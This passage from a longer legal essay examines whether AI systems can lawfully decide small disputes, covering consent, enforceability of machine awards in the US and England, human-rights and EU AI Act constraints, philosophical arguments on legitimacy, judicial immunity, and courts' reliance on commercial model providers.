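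Vos's comparison with choice of law supports limits here. Under EU rules that the UK has kept, a trader's terms can name a foreign law, but they generally cannot remove protections that the consumer's own country makes compulsory. English arbitration law goes further by making an arbitration clause in a consumer contract automatically unfair for claims of up to £5,000, so the customer could take the £400 claim to court whatever the terms said. American consumers have much less protection. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the US Supreme Court enforced an arbitration clause in a standard phone contract, although California law treated its ban on class claims as unconscionable.

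Vos's wording has become stricter. In February 2026, he allowed an exception to the principle that humans make final decisions, for people who had "accepted some other method of determination in advance". By August, according to Legal Futures' *Vos*, the exception required "freely and fully informed consent". Ticking a box, which might satisfy the February wording, is unlikely to meet that standard.

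The European Court of Human Rights made a similar distinction in *Mutu and Pechstein v. Switzerland* (2018). The speed skater Claudia Pechstein had to accept sports arbitration or give up competing professionally, so the court held that she had not freely waived her right to a fair tribunal. A customer who can buy a table elsewhere has more choice than Pechstein did, unless every marketplace uses the same clause.

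### When one side picks the model

Consent means even less if the company also chooses the decider. Lemon's win rate rose from 86% to 95% between two versions of Claude, so a company that picks the version can affect who wins without changing its terms.

Companies have tried this with human arbitrators, under terms that their employees and customers had formally accepted. In 1999 a US federal appeals court refused to enforce a scheme in which the restaurant chain Hooters controlled the list of arbitrators for its employees' claims. In 2009 the National Arbitration Forum, which decided large numbers of American credit card debt cases, stopped taking consumer cases days after Minnesota's attorney general sued it over alleged ties to debt collectors.

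Under the English Arbitration Act 1996, an arbitrator's authority is personal and ends with their death. If parties could appoint a machine, the nearest equivalent would be to treat a replacement model as a new arbitrator, requiring fresh consent from both sides. This safeguard would prevent a company from installing an update that moves thousands of customers to a version more favourable to the company. The forum could avoid seeking new consent by keeping the agreed version running until pending cases finish.

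### A machine's award in an American court

The US Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 lets the winner of an arbitration turn the award into a court judgment quickly, and a court can refuse only on narrow grounds. Evans (2026), in *The Silicon Arbiter*, argues that an award made by a machine alone does not qualify.

The argument starts from the rule that judges give a statute's words the meaning they had when Congress passed it. In 1925, "arbitrator" meant a person. The grounds for setting an award aside, such as corruption, partiality and misconduct, also assume a decider who can behave badly. If these grounds cannot apply to a program, a court would have to enforce its awards with no real means of reviewing them. Evans reasons that the parties cannot solve this by agreeing to a broader meaning of "arbitrator", because the Supreme Court held in *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008) that parties cannot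 add their own grounds for review.

The agreement would still have some effect. Evans compares it to an agreement to let a coin or an astrologer decide, which binds the parties as a contract but does not produce an arbitral award. If a program ordered the café owner to pay $12,500 and the owner refused, the tiler would have to sue for breach of contract, with the cost and delay that arbitration was meant to avoid.

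Other American scholars disagree. According to Evans, Imre Szalai argues that the merchants who campaigned for the Act wanted flexible, efficient ways to settle disputes, so it should be broad enough to cover machines. Dimitrios Ioannidis finds nothing in federal arbitration law that forbids them. David Horton agrees with Evans that the Act covers only decisions by a person, but concludes that each state can therefore make its own rules.

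Evans's reading of the 1925 text is plausible, but the argument from *Hall Street* is weak. The Supreme Court read the Act's list of grounds for review as complete, but the Act has no comparable list of who may arbitrate, and parties have traditionally been free to pick almost anyone. American courts do not yet seem to have been asked to enforce a machine-only award.

Evans thinks the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator is probably lawful, because a person reviews the draft and can reject it. But Evans doesn't think a reviewer who only checks for obvious errors is acting as an arbitrator. So the validity of the tiler's award could depend on how carefully the reviewer read the draft, and the tiler has agreed not to call the reviewer as a witness.

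### Three routes in England

Meliniotis (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*, asks whether an English court would enforce a construction decision made by a program alone. There seems to be no reported case on this, so he works through the possible routes.

The winner could present the machine's result as an arbitration award or as the decision of a construction adjudicator, whose quick rulings bind the parties until a court or arbitrator decides otherwise. But Meliniotis argues that English law treats both jobs as personal. The winner could instead call the result an *expert determination*, in which the parties agree to accept a specialist's answer and courts rarely interfere. The specialist can be a firm of accountants, but people did the work in every reported case.

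The winner's best argument is that the program is just an agreed formula. Borrowers often promise to pay interest at a set margin above the Bank of England's base rate, whatever that turns out to be, and the parties could likewise promise to pay whatever amount the program produces. Meliniotis answers that the base rate is a fact anyone can look up, while the program would weigh rival claims and decide who is right. He thinks public policy should stop people from committing in advance to such a result when no person is responsible for it and no court can properly supervise it. They would still be free to settle on the basis of the program's answer once they had seen it.

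Under this distinction, a marketplace would have a stronger legal basis for using a crude rule than a language model, even if the rule made more mistakes. A rule that the seller keeps the money if the courier scanned the parcel at the buyer's postcode looks like an interest clause, whereas a language model that compares two photographs of a hallway is judging.

The law probably lets two companies settle a dispute by tossing a coin, so it would also be strange if it did not let them use a program that bases its decision on the case file. Meliniotis could reply that a program's written verdict looks like a judgment, whereas the result of a coin toss does not. That is a good reason to protect consumers but a weaker one to protect companies that knew what they were buying.

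Vos is less categorical. He thinks a loser could in theory challenge a machine's award as contrary to public policy, or resist its enforcement abroad on the same ground under the New York Convention, the 1958 treaty on foreign awards. Whether the result counts as an award matters because a loser who misses the usual 28-day deadline for challenging an award may be stuck with it, but can probably ignore a result that isn't an award until the winner sues.

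### What a statute can authorise

A statute can bind people who never agreed to automated adjudication, including a defendant who never responds. Estonian legislation already authorises the country's automated payment orders. England's online money claims service is a smaller example. When a defendant admits a debt but asks for time to pay, an algorithm sets the instalments, and a dissatisfied party can ask a judge to reconsider, as Meliniotis notes.

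In both systems, software acts only when nobody is contesting the debt. The English example still raises a concern, because deciding what a poor debtor can afford each month is the part of a small claim that most needs mercy, and Briggs suggests that people are better at mercy than machines.

Vos believes that replacing judges in contested cases would need legislation, because the right to a human judge is deeply rooted in Britain's constitution. Whether to pass it is what Briggs calls a "democratic question", and he does not think judges should answer it. He guesses that most taxpayers would let a robot decide a dispute over a second-hand kettle, but would want a person if their liberty, home, children or solvency were at risk. He formed this view in discussions ten years ago and accepts that the line may move. His opinion will carry more weight from January 2027, when he becomes president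 of the UK Supreme Court (So, 2026, *Ex-civil justice deputy head Michael Briggs announced as UK Supreme Court president*).

The amount at stake would be a poor way to draw that line on its own, because even a small judgment can affect the debtor's housing. In England, an unpaid £400 judgment stays on a public register for six years and can prevent the debtor from getting a mortgage.

Parliament may also act too late. In 2016 Briggs recommended creating a committee to write rules for online courts. Legislation took six years, and by May 2026 the committee had not issued final rules. In the meantime, groups of civil servants and judges supervised the new technology in private. If the same happens with AI, ministers will consult the public only after the courts already depend on it.

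### An independent and impartial tribunal

A statute must also be compatible with human rights. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal established by law". Vos doubts that an AI can be such a tribunal, but acknowledges that others disagree.

One argument against Vos is that the text does not say a tribunal must consist of people. The European Court of Human Rights defines a tribunal mainly by its function, which is to decide matters within its powers by applying rules of law after an organised procedure. To judge independence, it looks at who appoints the members, how long they serve and what protects them from outside pressure. A program has no career or friendships with the parties that could influence its decisions.

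But these tests also count against a program, whose term of office lasts only until its next update. If a justice ministry could change the program's instructions at will, it would have a power over the tribunal that no minister has over a judge, including in the many small disputes to which public bodies are parties. In a 2020 case about the appointment of judges in Iceland, the court also held that a tribunal must consist of judges selected on merit, meaning both technical competence and moral integrity. Testing can show that a program is competent, but it is unclear how anyone could show that it has integrity. Vos's doubt therefore seems justified for a machine that decides alone with no appeal.

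Automated adjudication is easier to defend if the machine makes only the first decision. The Strasbourg court has long accepted that a first decision can fall short of article 6 if the loser can then go to a court with full power to reconsider the case. Parliament could probably let software decide small claims on that basis, provided that any loser could get a fresh hearing before a judge at a price that made sense for a £400 claim. British Columbia's form of court review, in which the judge has to accept any reasonable finding of fact, might not be enough.

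### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI in courts but does not authorise a court to use it as a judge. It classes AI as "high-risk" if it helps judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to the facts. According to *Recital 61*, the same applies to tools that ADR bodies use when the outcome has legal effects. People must be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. The recital also states that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity", but as part of the preamble it guides how judges interpret the Act and does not create a ban by itself.

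*Administration of justice and democratic processes*, the European Commission's guidance on the AI Act Service Desk, sorts common tools into categories. The last column applies these categories to disputes described earlier.

| What the AI does | Treatment under the Act | What an error could do |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts a small-claims decision or payment order | High-risk, with no exception | The customer loses a good claim |
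| Recommends whether a court should accept a claim | High-risk, even if staff review it | The claim never reaches a judge |
| Sorts incoming claims by type | Exempt | The claim goes to the wrong desk |
| Builds a timeline from the evidence | Outside the high-risk rules | A wrong date defeats the café owner's defence |
| Finds delivery addresses and sends documents | Outside the high-risk rules | A debtor who has moved loses without knowing of the claim |

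The errors in the last two rows are worrying because either one can decide a case. Estonia's payment-order software may fall entirely outside the Act, because the Act's definition of AI does not cover programs that only follow rules written by people.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* attributes the delay to a shortage of the technical standards and assessment bodies on which the duties depend. Until December 2027, a European court can use a model to draft small-claims decisions without meeting these duties.

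### If the results are good enough

The law professor Eugene Volokh proposed a test for machine judges in "Chief Justice Robots" (2019). Experts would compare a program's judicial opinions with those written by humans, without knowing who wrote which. If they found the program's opinions at least as persuasive, he argues, society should accept it as a judge without asking how it reached its conclusions. Richard Susskind argues in *Online Courts and the Future of Justice* (2019) that people want the outcomes courts deliver more than they want courts, and that a machine need not reason like a judge to deliver them.

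Neilson (2026), in *The AI fear keeping a chief justice up at night*, reports that Peter Quinlan, the chief justice of Western Australia, fears that AI could one day produce fairer and more predictable outcomes than human judges.

The argument from results is strong for a £400 dispute, since most customers would never have had a judge hear their case anyway. But Volokh's test can miss errors of fact. A program that accepted a doctored photograph of a hallway as real could still write a persuasive opinion, and an expert who read only the opinion would not notice the mistake.

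Even a program that was always right would have the retired neighbour's problem, because people are not obliged to obey it just because it is right. The philosopher Joseph Raz gives the best answer in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argues that someone has legitimate authority over you if you are more likely to do what you already have reason to do by following their orders than by relying on your own judgment. The joiner already has a reason to repay the £400 if he never delivered the table. If he is right about his own disputes 60% of the time and a program is right 94% of the time, he will do what he should more often by obeying the program.

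But several programs and the neighbour could all meet that standard and still disagree about this table. Something has to determine whose answer counts, and in practice that is an agreement or a statute. Good results are a reason to give a program authority, but they do not give it authority by themselves.

### Proofs, arguments and a human decision

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller offers a different objection in "The Forms and Limits of Adjudication" (1978). He argues that people take part in elections by voting, in trade by bargaining, and in adjudication by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments. In his view, anything that makes those proofs and arguments pointless destroys the adjudication. A program that decided refund claims from the customer's postcode and shopping history would not be adjudicating by Fuller's standard, even if it was right 99% of the time, because nothing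 the customer said could make a difference.

Fuller's objection does not rule out every machine. A language model processes the parties' evidence and arguments, and a forum can rerun the case without them to see whether they affect the verdict. Meliniotis would reject this reply. Drawing on another of Fuller's books and on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, he argues that giving and answering reasons is something people do with each other, and that a program only produces text that resembles it. If he is right, no test could answer the objection. But it is hard to see what a customer loses when a program replaces a hurried adjudicator who reads the papers and never meets the customer. The argument is much stronger when someone needs another person to acknowledge that they were wronged.

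In "A Right to a Human Decision" (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, rejects a general right to a human judge. Huq considers several possible grounds for such a right, including accuracy and people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, and concludes that none justifies it. Huq instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a program is well calibrated if the probabilities it gives match how often things happen. For example, if it gives the customer a 70% chance of being right in a group of disputes, the customer should be right in about 70% of them.

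Huq wrote mostly about decisions by the state, such as bail, where later events can reveal some mistakes. Small disputes seldom allow that check. A customer could show that a program was badly calibrated only if people decided a sample of its cases again, so the right to a good machine decision would still depend on human judgment.

The best remaining argument for a human decider is that a person can be held responsible for the verdict. Meliniotis argues that human bias is spread over many individuals, each of whom a party can challenge and a higher court can correct, while a widely used model repeats the same bias everywhere. That is a good argument against using one model for everything, but it supports a human decider only if somebody actually holds that person responsible.

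### Who answers for a wrong verdict

An American case shows how little a losing party can do directly. T. Matthew Phillips, a lawyer representing himself in his divorce, had five motions refused together because they lacked a required heading. According to Yona's *No Can Sue*, he said the heading was there but not in capital letters, and took this as proof that a program had made the decision. He sued the judge, Mari Parlade, in federal court, arguing that a ruling made entirely by AI was not a judicial act.

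On 12 August 2026, Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the case. She held that issuing a ruling is "clearly a normal judicial function", so judicial immunity, which protects judges from lawsuits over their decisions, applied even if the allegation was true. Volokh points out in *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order Is Covered by Judicial* (Reason, 2026) that a litigant can still raise the use of AI on appeal or in disciplinary proceedings.

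The ruling does not establish that Parlade used AI, and Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made*, notes that no fact in it supports the claim. The ruling also does not make AI verdicts valid, since judicial immunity covers even malicious rulings. It comes from a single trial-level judge, and Phillips cited no authority for his position. The case was at least Phillips's tenth in federal court over state court matters, according to the US District Court for the District of Nevada's *Order to Show Cause* (2025).

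Still, the result fits poorly with the reason judges have immunity. Meliniotis quotes an English case from 1827 in which the court said judges need protection to be "free in thought and independent in judgment". A judge who signs a draft without reading it has exercised neither free thought nor independent judgment. But if an allegation of AI use were enough to remove immunity, any disappointed litigant could make one. Appeal courts and disciplinary bodies are better placed to act, provided they can see a log of what the judge did.

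Named judges can at least explain their mistakes. The Washington Times (2025) reported that two US federal judges had withdrawn rulings containing invented material. According to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), one judge said that a law student had used AI in violation of the student's school policy, and the other said that a clerk's AI-assisted draft had gone out before anyone checked it. The mistakes came to light because they were conspicuous, whereas a plausible error about who received a parcel would probably have gone unnoticed.

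Under Brazil's rules, judges who use a private subscription model are personally and entirely responsible for the result. Briggs notes that the rules create no equivalent liability for tools the courts supply. That encourages judges to use approved tools, but it leaves open who is liable when an approved tool is wrong.

One answer is to charge the forum for its errors. Take the earlier example of a forum that issues 10,000 verdicts a quarter, gets 800 wrong and corrects 60 on appeal. If it had to pay £400 for every error corrected on appeal, it would owe £24,000, and it could cut that bill by making appeals harder. If it instead paid a levy based on an outside auditor's estimate of its error rate, it could save money only by making fewer mistakes. A levy covering the full cost of the errors would be £32 a verdict, but a regulator could charge much less and still give the forum a reason to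 improve.

### Courts that rent their judgment

Judges swear an oath and professional rules bind lawyers, but Briggs points out that the models belong to a few large, mostly American corporations that owe the UK no loyalty and exist to make money. Vos warns that countries could lose control over their private law to the home states of the main models, especially the US and China. A supplier could raise prices, withdraw a version in the middle of a case, or change how a model treats weak evidence without any legislature voting on it.

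The company whose model drafts a court's decisions might also be a party to a dispute, for example when a customer claims back a £20 monthly subscription from it. English law is strict about human judges in a similar position. In 1852 the House of Lords set aside decisions by the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, because he owned shares in the canal company that had won before him, although nobody suggested that this had influenced him. By the same standard, a court should send the subscription claim to a person or to another company's model.

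Courts could depend less on a model's developer by running a downloadable model on their own computers, where they could keep the same version for as long as they needed it. They would still rely on choices the developer made in training, and they would need staff who could test and replace the model. Briggs doubts that publicly funded courts will invest anything like as much in AI as the big law firms that appear before them.
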